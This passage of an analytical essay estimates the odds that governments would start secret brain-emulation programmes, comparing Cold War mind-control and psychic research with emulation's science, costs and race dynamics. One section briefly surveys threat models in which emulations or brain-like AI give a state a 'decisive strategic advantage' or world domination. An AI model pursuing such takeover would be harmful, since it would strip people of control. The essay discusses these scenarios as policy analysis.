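Part of this argument applies directly to secret programmes. If crash programmes are very rare, Laplace's 17 per cent may be far too high, and no realistic track record would expose the error. A government might also hide a programme for decades, so that nobody could score the forecast even after the programme had started. But the argument is weaker for exploratory programmes, which are not rare and have at least some comparable cases. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree, and they object to using such numbers in public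 policy, not to forecasting as an academic exercise.

The blogger Scott Alexander defends assigning probabilities to one-off events in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He argues that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50 per cent. Most people find that absurdly high, but only because they already know, for example, that most technologies have not destroyed the world. They are using a base rate, whether or not they state it.

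His starting point has a weakness because it depends on how the options are listed. Someone who knows nothing would put the chance of a programme at 50 per cent if the options were "a programme" and "no programme", but at two in three if they were "no programme", "a small one" and "a large one". So the reference class problem arises again even with no cases to classify. But Alexander's larger point still holds, because anyone who rejects both figures must be relying on some knowledge of how governments behave.

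Decisions also imply rough probabilities. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would save $10 million if a rival started a programme. If money is all that matters, the precaution is worth buying when the chance of a programme is above 10 per cent. An official who considers these figures and declines acts as if the chance were lower, even if he refuses to discuss probabilities.

*Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* offers a different way to decide, in which people propose courses of action, criticise them, and choose the one that best survives criticism. An official could do this without estimating any probabilities. But one obvious criticism of an expensive precaution is that the danger is too unlikely to justify it, and that criticism is hard to answer without some idea of how likely the danger is.

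The official in this example needs to know only whether the chance is above or below 10 per cent. For an exploratory programme, the estimates from the four cases range from about 64 to 83 per cent, so the disputed corrections would not change his decision. For a crash programme, they range from 7 to 44 per cent, so his choice of reference class could decide whether he buys the precaution.

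## How does brain emulation differ from the earlier technologies?

MKUltra and Stargate can help estimate how likely governments are to pursue brain emulation only if governments would face a similar choice. Cold War officials could test a drug or a psychic cheaply, and few outsiders could check what they found. Emulation has a better scientific basis than mind control or remote viewing, but it would cost far more, and researchers publish most of their progress on it.

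| Feature | Mind-control drugs | Remote viewing | Brain emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does known science permit it? | Drugs alter minds, but nobody knows how one could direct a mind | No known mechanism | Probably, but nobody knows how much detail it needs |
| Cost of a first test | $65,515 for the CIA's first programme | $874 | Very little to rerun a published fly model; about $100 million for a convincing emulation of a small brain |
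| Cost of the whole | Millions of dollars; total unknown | About $20 million, without success | Perhaps tens of billions of dollars for a human brain |
| Can others verify partial progress? | The effects are easy to see, control is not | Experts disagreed about the same data | Yes for brain maps, less easily for working models |
| How much of the work do researchers publish? | University work on LSD, but few of the CIA's own results | Some early trials; secret contracts later | Most maps and models, but few of the recordings from living brains |

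### Does known science permit it?

The CIA's drug research started from a real effect, since LSD alters minds, though nobody can use it to direct them. Remote viewing had no such basis, because no known signal could carry a picture of a Soviet test site to a man in California.

Emulation requires no unknown force or signal. Neurons, the brain's signalling cells, work by electricity and chemistry. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the nerve impulse, based on experiments with squid. Modellers still use these equations.

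But as *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* points out, even a perfect scan would be useless without knowing the rules by which neurons compute and change.

Emulation could still prove impractical. If behaviour depends on how individual molecules move, a computer would have to simulate that movement. Zanichelli and colleagues note that such simulations cover a few microseconds at best, and they consider it unrealistic to simulate even one neuron this way for a useful length of time.

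### What a scan has to capture

The thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's signals, are about 50 nanometres wide, and the gap at a synapse is only 20 to 30 nanometres. Specialists therefore usually ask for a resolution of 10 to 20 nanometres in every direction, whereas the experts in 2008 accepted slices 50 nanometres thick.

At 20 nanometres per image, software has to follow an axon through 50,000 images to trace one millimetre of it. If it makes one mistake per 50,000 images on average, it will trace about 37 per cent of one-millimetre stretches correctly. People then have to find and correct the errors, and this proofreading has been the most expensive part of brain mapping.

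Images of a whole human brain at 10-nanometre resolution would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). All the digital storage in the world came to an estimated 16 zettabytes in 2025. One compression method shrinks such images by a factor of up to 128 without spoiling the tracing of neurons. That would leave roughly 20 exabytes, enough to fill several large data centres.

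### What the wiring leaves out

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. Researchers made nearly all existing connectomes with electron microscopes, which show the shape of a synapse but little of its chemistry. The microscopes don't show which receptors a synapse has, and they often miss gap junctions, the direct electrical links between cells. They also show little about neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond. Chemists have found 500 to 850 peptides in the mouse brain, about half of them signalling molecules of this general kind, and researchers can track only a few in a living animal.

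Scientists may be able to work out some of the missing information from a cell's shape. Zanichelli and colleagues describe experiments in which Holler's group measured the strength of synapses in one area of mouse cortex and then examined them under an electron microscope. Larger synapses were reliably stronger. If this holds throughout the brain, a good map would also supply many of the connection strengths.

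The ability to learn is harder to recover, because a scan records the brain at one moment and synapses can change within minutes. A model with the right connections but no rules for changing them might remember the original person's childhood but be unable to remember a new conversation.

Recordings from living brains could fill some of these gaps, but nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. The best recordings cover about half of the roughly 300 neurons in a nematode worm and about a million of the 70 million in a mouse. Most of the mouse brain is out of reach because tissue scatters light. In people, surgeons have recorded about a hundred neurons at a time with a single probe.

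Even a complete recording of neural activity might not be enough to work out the connection strengths, since different combinations of strengths can produce the same activity. Experimenters can find out which combination is right by switching neurons on or off and watching the others. A fruit fly's 140,000 neurons form nearly 20 billion possible pairs, counting each direction separately, but only about 0.01 per cent of them touch. If neurons that don't touch have little direct effect on each other, about two million pairs remain to test.

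Nobody could do this throughout a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning how structure determines function in small animals, then using those rules to fill in the missing values for larger brains. Much of the case for human emulation depends on this step, which nobody has yet shown will work.

### How much computing would it need?

The computing power needed to emulate a human brain depends on how much detail matters. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated about 10¹⁸ calculations per second if neurons are modelled as only firing or staying silent, and about 10²² if their electrical behaviour is modelled in detail. Earlier estimates by other researchers centred on roughly 10¹⁵, according to *How to upload a mind in three not so easy steps*.

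In *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a web summary of their report, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) revise the figure to about 10¹⁹ calculations per second and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. That rate is ten times the 2008 estimate for simple neurons but a thousandth of the one for detailed neurons. For a mouse, the summary gives 5 to 10 × 10¹⁵ calculations per second, but the full report gives about 10¹⁴. Since the two differ by a factor of 50 or more, these numbers are only a rough guide.

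Schons estimates in *Building Brains on a Computer* that a simple mouse model would need about 20 graphics processors and a human one about 20,000. The processors would spend most of their time waiting for data to move between them.

In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on 14,000 graphics processors. The model ran 120 times slower than a real brain. The researchers had to guess the connections from an MRI scan, which cannot show single cells, and they gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of the usual number of synapses. Their computer was roughly large enough, but they lacked the data to make the model behave like a person.

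### The fruit fly in 2026

The fruit fly is the most complex adult animal whose whole brain scientists have mapped. In 2024, the FlyWire project published a connectome of a female's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Proofreading it took 33 person-years. In September 2026, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced the publication of a connectome of a male's brain and nerve cord, with about 166,000 neurons, and called it the largest brain map to date.

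Philip Shiu and his colleagues used the FlyWire map to build a model of the female's brain. They treated each neuron as a leaky container that fills as signals arrive. In simplified form, its voltage V follows

τ dV/dt = (V₀ − V) + input,

where V₀ is the resting voltage and τ sets how slowly the charge leaks away. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. The strength of the connection from one neuron to another is

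w = ± W × n,

where n is the number of synapses between them. The sign is positive if the first neuron excites the second and negative if it inhibits it. W is the same for the whole brain, and it was the only number the team had to fit. They chose it so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second would drive a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts to about 80 per cent of its maximum rate.

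The model's predictions agreed with 91 per cent of 164 experimental results. This is strong evidence that the wiring matters, because nobody could fit so many results by adjusting a single number, W. But the team mainly tested feeding and grooming, whose circuits biologists already understood well, and they had used the feeding circuit to set W. The model also had no gap junctions, and its neurons were silent until stimulated.

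On 8 March 2026, Andregg announced in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026) that his company, Eon Systems, had connected this model to a simulated body, and claimed "91% behavior accuracy". The figure probably comes from the 164 earlier results. If so, it does not measure how closely the virtual fly behaves like a real one. The FlyWire map leaves out the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so Eon needed some other way to turn the model's output into leg movements.

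According to TechYes' *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer*, Eon released videos but no detailed methods, scientific paper or independent test. Eon also said it wanted to emulate a mouse brain within two years. Shiu owns shares in Eon and co-wrote the State of Brain Emulation report, though a scientific journal published his model well before the announcement.

Two weeks later, other researchers gave a good reason to distrust the videos. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes their preprint, in which they used deep learning to train a network based on a worm's connectome to control a virtual fly's body. If the wiring of a legless worm can be trained to move a virtual fly, the fly's movement is weak evidence that the model controlling it works like a fly's brain.

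Supporters of emulation were critical too. Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* calls for careful definitions and agreed criteria for success. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* quotes a neuroscientist who wanted "extraordinary evidence, not just cool visuals". Carboncopies would have welcomed a real upload, so self-interest does not explain its objection.

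Researchers still agree on few criteria for what counts as a brain emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues define a minimal brain emulation as one that covers nearly all the neurons, uses an accurate connectome and runs at the speed of neural firing, among other things. "Nearly all" means 90 per cent in one version of their report and 95 per cent in the other. Shiu's model includes about 90 per cent of the fly's neurons, so whether it qualifies could depend on the version used. A model that meets the minimum can still be inaccurate.

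A better test exists for zebrafish larvae. Researchers recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one fish and published the data as a benchmark called ZAPBench. A model is given ten seconds of activity and must predict the next thirty, and its score is the average error per neuron. Anyone can run the test. Stargate's supporters and critics never had a comparable test, because they could not agree on what a good score in a remote-viewing trial meant.

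### From a cubic millimetre to a whole mouse

In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the brain. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The researchers had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while the mouse was alive, so they could compare what cells did with how they were connected. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, funded the work, but the data are public. By January 2025 people had proofread only about 1,700 of the axons, so most of the map was still uncorrected software output.

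Wellcome's *Scaling connectomics* examines what it would take to map the whole brain. According to Schons, Wellcome estimated that imaging would cost $200–300 million and proofreading another $7–21 billion, or $100–300 per neuron, and that the project could take 17 years.

In tests, Google's PATHFINDER software has since reportedly let people proofread 84 times as much tissue in the same time. If that held for the whole mouse brain, Wellcome's estimate for proofreading would fall to about $80–250 million, and the total to roughly $280–550 million. The result comes from a preprint and unusually good images, so the real saving may be smaller.

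Schons sees a path to a mouse connectome in about five years for $100 million. This estimate relies partly on protein "barcodes" that give each neuron its own colour, and on expansion microscopy, which swells tissue in a gel until an ordinary light microscope can show its synapses. Later in the essay, he estimates that a first mouse connectome would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, which fits the Wellcome figures better.

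A working emulation would cost more than a connectome, the map of a brain's connections. Schons guesses about $1 billion for a mouse emulation in the 2030s and tens of billions for a human one by the late 2040s. He warns that the mouse could easily cost ten times as much and that the human could take another 20 to 50 years. He estimates that the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion at current equipment prices, so his lower figure for a complete emulation assumes that prices will fall. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects that connectomes will cost about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would still be about $86 billion for a human brain.

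Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many brains, so they would not have any particular person's memories. A government that wanted a thousand copies of its best weapons engineer would have to wait for a further advance, and Schons does not estimate what that advance would cost.

### What would $20 million buy?

US consumer prices have roughly tripled since the mid-1980s, so the $20 million that American agencies spent on psychic research would be about $60 million today.

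At about $100 per neuron, $60 million would map four fruit-fly brains. Mouse neurons cost more to map because they are larger and have more branches. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of proofreading a difficult one at $400 to $1,000. At those prices, $60 million would cover 60,000 to 150,000 neurons, which is 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of a mouse brain, or at most about two neurons in a million of a human brain.

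A project led by Harvard suggests that mapping could be cheaper. It has $33 million to map 10 cubic millimetres of mouse hippocampus, a region important for memory. At that rate, $60 million would cover about 18 cubic millimetres, or 4 per cent of a mouse brain. But if the tissue is as dense as the MICrONS sample, the budget allows less than $30 per neuron, so the project can succeed only if proofreading becomes far cheaper than it was for MICrONS. Changes at the National Institutes of Health seem to have disrupted the project's funding in 2025, although the technical work has apparently continued.

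The difference is even greater for a first test. The CIA paid $874 for its first test of Ingo Swann in 1972, or about $7,000 in today's money. In brain mapping, $7,000 might pay for proofreading seven difficult mouse neurons, from which a government would learn nothing about whether emulation works.

### What would a cheap look reveal?

A state has a better reason to pursue emulation than it ever had to pursue telepathy. Suppose an official gives emulation a one in ten chance of working and thinks it would be worth $1 trillion. On these invented numbers, the expected benefit is $100 billion, compared with $10 million in the similar example for remote viewing. Results from flies and mice would also help the official revise his estimate and decide when to stop, whereas Kenneth Kress, the CIA's project officer for remote viewing, never had such reliable evidence.

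But a small secret study of the kind Cold War governments usually funded would reveal much less about emulation. Anyone can download the fly connectome, and Schons says consumer gaming hardware can run a model of that size. A secret team with the £18,000 that Britain spent on remote viewing could do little more than repeat published work. Schons thinks a convincing emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons would take about $100 million, and even success would not show whether the method works for people.

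A programme large enough to get well ahead of the public research would be difficult to hide. Twenty of the fastest electron microscopes would need about four years to image a mouse brain. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume, so imaging one would take about 19,000 of these microscopes a decade. Advanced microscopes of this type cost between $0.5 million and $10 million each, and only a handful of facilities have several of them. The field is also so small that colleagues would probably notice if its leading researchers stopped publishing, as Georgy Flyorov noticed when American physicists stopped publishing on fission.

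Newer methods could make such work less conspicuous. One team used expansion microscopy and a standard light microscope to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain in six and a half hours. At that speed, one microscope would need about nine months to image a cubic millimetre. Using more microscopes would shorten this, and buying them would attract little attention because many universities and hospitals already own similar instruments.

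Brain research is also less open than the published maps suggest. Experts told Zanichelli and colleagues privately that less than 5 per cent of existing neural recording data is public. A government with good unpublished recordings could use them to improve a model built on a public connectome, and outsiders would find this much harder to detect than a hall full of electron microscopes.

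## Would fear of a rival start a secret emulation programme?

Most published arguments about competition over brain emulation concern what a winner could do with it. The Cold War cases are better evidence of how a government behaves earlier, when the technology is unproven and a rival only seems to be ahead.

### What could the winner do?

Shulman's argument rests on loyalty as well as cheap labour. He thinks a government could test a saved copy's loyalty by staging situations for it and inspecting its software, then make any number of copies with the same motives. If the government replaced each copy with a fresh one after a short period of work, the copies' loyalties would have no time to drift. It could staff an army, a police force and a civil service this way.

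Shulman also cites economic models in which an emulation economy might double in size every few weeks. A country that banned emulation would soon fall far behind one that allowed it, and might drop the ban out of fear. With a large enough lead, one country could disarm the rest. It might also be more willing to fight a nuclear war that would destroy the enemy but kill 90 per cent of its own emulations, because it could replace them by copying the survivors.

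Copies could also help two states that distrusted each other to keep the peace. Joint teams of copied inspectors could enforce a treaty, and the states could reset the inspectors regularly so that they took no military secrets home. But these inspectors would not exist until somebody had built an emulation, so they could not prevent a race to build the first one.

Shulman argues from incentives and does not discuss any past arms race. Early emulations might give their owner less of a lead than he suggests. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that running one emulation at normal speed would take about 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and relies on a forecast that the world will have the equivalent of 40 million by the end of 2026. A thousand copies would use half of that supply. A country that developed emulation in the 2040s could presumably run far more copies from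 the start.

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude for a similar reason that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because computers would still be slower and its effects more gradual. Their argument is about technology and incentives, and much of it depends on computer security. If computing power is easy to steal, they think emulation is more likely to destabilise relations between states. If owners can protect their computers, open research, which they tentatively favour, looks safer than secret research.

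A government could also steal an emulation instead of starting a secret programme. A spy who copied a finished one would save it decades of neuroscience research.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom looks at how long rivals took to match the first atomic bomb, the first satellite and other strategic technologies. The gap was usually a few months to a few years. He asks whether a leader could turn such a gap into a "decisive strategic advantage". *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* quotes his definition of the term as an advantage sufficient for "complete world domination". According to *Superintelligence 27*, part of Katja Grace's reading guide to the book, he thinks emulation would extend the leader's lead and perhaps let it develop AI with little interference. He also warns that emulation research could produce brain-like AI before it produced an emulation.

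In the comments on *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), an earlier part of the guide, readers argued about whether the United States could have dominated the world with its first atomic bombs. One reader doubted it because the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany. Whoever led in emulation could be vulnerable too. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* points out that if emulations lived in a few giant cities, a few big bombs could destroy them all.

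The economist Robin Hanson expects many competing emulations rather than a single winner. His Overcoming Bias post *Shulman On Superorgs* treats Shulman's paper as an argument for the view that one powerful mind will soon rule the world. Hanson had recently debated that view with its main advocate, Eliezer Yudkowsky. The history Hanson draws on is mainly that of economic growth.

Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of a book on emulation, lists three technologies that emulation needs: cheap, fast computers; cheap, fast scanners; and good models of brain cells. Secrecy depends on which comes last. If it is computers, everybody can watch the price fall, and nobody is likely to get far ahead. If it is the cell models, the first team to finish them could start running emulations at once on existing machines, and rivals might have no warning.

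### How likely is each step?

The table gives rough odds for a government that already believes a rival is close to emulating a human brain. They are judgments based on the Cold War record and on how emulation differs from the earlier technologies.

| Step | Starting point | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Small secret study within five years | The government fears a rival's lead | 70–90% |
| Crash programme | The same fear, before anyone has emulated a mouse | Under 5% |
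| Crash programme | The same fear, after a convincing mouse emulation | 20–50% |
| Five more years of funding after poor results | A small programme exists | 50–75% |
| Serious abuse of living people | A small programme exists | 5–15% |
| Serious abuse of living people | A crash programme exists | 20–50% |
| False reports help researchers in a rival country get money | People suspect a secret programme | 60–80% |
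| False reports start a programme that nobody was already promoting | People suspect a secret programme | 5–15% |

In three of the four Cold War cases, the government paid for research within about five years of having a reason to worry. The exception was Pandora, which the Americans started twelve years after they noticed the microwaves in Moscow. By Laplace's rule, three cases out of four give a 67 per cent chance that a government worried about a rival's emulation work would start a small secret study within about five years. Any cases in which a government refused to pay for research and left no record would lower that figure.

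Emulation should raise the fear of a rival again, because officials would not have to believe in an unknown force, as they did with psychic powers. They could start from public material, since Zanichelli and colleagues have published their data, their code and a cost calculator. China, Japan, South Korea, the United States and others already support large brain projects, and an agency could secretly pass money through these, as the CIA once did through foundations. But it might see no need for secrecy, since US intelligence openly funded the MICrONS map of mouse brain tissue.

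These odds apply only to governments that are already afraid. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper about racing to build superintelligent AI, points out that a state unaware of a technology's military importance has no motive to race for it. Probably few senior officials have thought much about emulation, so the chance that any given government is secretly studying it today is much lower.

None of the four mind programmes became a crash programme, and a government that tried to rush emulation now would soon run out of trained people, though it might manage the scan itself. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that scanning a human brain in a year would take about 16,000 light microscopes and 1,500–4,000 workers, roughly the workforce of a large factory. This assumes that somebody can combine today's fastest light microscopes with expansion microscopy, which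 nobody has yet done at the necessary resolution.

The government would also need to know the rules by which neurons change as they learn. The same post puts the cost of finding these rules at about $100 million if a million laboratory measurements are enough, and $5–10 billion if a hundred million measurements are needed. Nobody knows which figure is closer. This research may be the part of emulation best suited to a secret programme, since it would look like ordinary cell biology and the results would apply to almost every brain.

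A convincing mouse emulation would make a crash programme much more likely, because it would show that the method works in a mammal. Officials could then see human brain emulation as mainly a matter of scaling up the method, although recovering a particular person's memories might still be much harder.

Rivalry over AI may draw money and attention away from emulation. Emulation receives perhaps a few tens of millions of dollars a year, compared with hundreds of billions for AI. A government afraid of falling behind in AI would probably see emulation as a slower way to get the same advantage.

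Secret research programmes can survive poor results. MKUltra continued after a report concluded that communist interrogators had no secret drug, and other sponsors funded Stargate after the CIA stopped paying for it. Britain, however, stopped after one cheap study. An emulation programme would face clearer tests than Stargate did, but its managers could always say, perhaps correctly, that success was twenty years away.

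An emulation programme might also have something useful to show before it emulated a whole brain. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that any serious project would produce partial emulations long before a whole one, and that AI developers would exploit them. It concedes that a model of the brain's fast electrical signals, without the ability to learn, would be about as useful as existing language models. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that $100 million of emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day, but the estimate comes from an appendix written mostly by an AI model. If the by-products are worth so little, they would not protect a failing programme for long.

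**Abuse of human subjects.** Only MKUltra is known to have abused people on a large scale, although Pentagon officials planned secret human experiments for Pandora. By Laplace's rule, one case in four gives a 33 per cent chance of such abuse in another programme. Researchers in a small emulation study would have less reason to harm anyone than those in MKUltra did, because they could use animal data and brains donated after death. Researchers in a crash programme would want recordings from living human brains, which require surgery, and freshly preserved brains from particular people. Prisoners and dying patients would be at the greatest risk.

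A working emulation would also tempt intelligence agencies as a means of interrogation. BLUEBIRD's teams were meant to find out whether agents were genuine. An agency could try to do this by questioning an emulation of the agent, resetting it to the same starting state and trying again until something worked. Shulman's loyalty tests would use much the same technique. Whether this counted as abuse would depend on whether the copy could suffer, and the table leaves it out. Such questioning would require an emulation with a particular person's memories, which Schons does not expect the first emulations to have.

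**Rumours and hoaxes.** The Nautilus story helped Soviet researchers get money, and Khrushchev's boasts helped create the missile gap. A claim about a secret laboratory is much harder to check than a published brain map. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Belfield and Ruhl, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) cites a warning from the AI expert Missy Cummings that a country could easily fake progress in AI and cause others to spend heavily chasing something unachievable. Emulation may be just as easy to fake, because a language model trained on someone's letters and diaries could pass for a copy of that person in a short demonstration.

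True information would probably also leak. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that a leakproof project is implausible, because staff move between employers and just knowing that something works helps competitors. Leaks could start a rival programme, but they could also expose a false story before it had much effect.

A hoax is unlikely to start a programme by itself, since even the Nautilus story seems only to have helped scientists who already wanted funding.

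### Is the atomic bomb a better comparison?

The telepathy and truth-drug programmes may be a weak guide to how states would pursue a technology that could work. They may have stayed small because their results were so poor. In 1942 physicists had good reason to think an atomic bomb was possible, and fear of Germany led the United States to start a crash programme. It began building the organisation before Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first chain reaction that December.

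The objection does not matter much for a small study. If governments would pay to investigate ideas as doubtful as telepathy, they would presumably pay to investigate a more plausible one.

The atomic bomb is the better comparison for a crash programme, but other governments did not respond as the Americans did. According to Belfield and Ruhl, Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942. His armaments minister and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers elsewhere. German physicists seem to have believed they were ahead, so Germany is still not an example of a government that feared a rival's progress and did nothing.

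The Soviet Union did have reason to fear a rival's lead, since its spies were reporting on the American and British work. Belfield and Ruhl nevertheless include it among the countries without a serious nuclear programme during the war. Its crash programme came after the United States dropped atomic bombs on Japan, and *Are you really in a race?* dates its first bomb test to 29 August 1949. Of these three governments, only the American one made an all-out effort before anybody had shown that the weapon worked.

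Emulation is further from success than the bomb was in 1942. If three or four years seemed too long to Germany, a government in an urgent crisis is unlikely to invest in a technology that may take more than twenty. A rich country at peace could wait longer, but then it would have time to let open research answer the hardest questions first.

The bomb also supports a lesson from the mind programmes, that a secret project can outlast the fear that started it. Germany surrendered in May 1945, three months before the United States used the bomb, yet the project continued. In July, seventy scientists signed a petition by the physicist Leo Szilard that recalled the project's original purpose, defence against the Nazis. Officials had much more reason to continue than the CIA had with MKUltra, because the bomb was about to succeed.

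### Does talk of a race help to cause one?

In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that describing AI development as a race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing, because the description might frighten governments into starting one. Belfield and Ruhl make a related argument from the missile gap and the German bomb, two cases in which able, well-informed Americans wrongly believed they were in a race. Publishing odds on secret emulation programmes could do similar harm. An official seeking money for one might quote "70–90 per cent" as the chance that a rival already has a programme, although the figure applies only to a government that is itself afraid.

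Some commentators already discuss emulation as a security problem. Observer Research Foundation (2026), an Indian think tank, warns that digitised minds in military or government systems could make decisions faster than people can, which might make a conflict more likely to escalate. The think tank is speculating, and it cites no official finding that any state is trying to build such minds.

Silence would not necessarily be safer, because enthusiasts would still approach governments privately, as Russell Targ did in 1972. Belfield and Ruhl recommend gathering intelligence vigorously and assessing it soberly. They even accept that American scientists were right to press for a bomb in 1942, given how little they knew about the German effort. But they complain that officials sidelined dissenting estimates of the missile gap and kept the real Soviet numbers secret for years. More open discussion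 might have corrected the overestimate sooner.

Talk of a race may also have less influence than the objection implies. War on the Rocks describes Cold War studies by analysts who had come to doubt the "action-reaction" model, in which each side arms because the other does. The Soviet Union funded telepathy research both with and without a known fear of the Americans, so calmer language in Washington would probably not have prevented all of it.

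A government that thinks of emulation as a "race" can also misjudge its own interests. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that AI is not clearly an arms race, because even a selfish competitor may not benefit from going fast. The same may be true of emulation. If a rival could steal the finished data, the country that hurried would pay for most of the research and might keep its lead only briefly.
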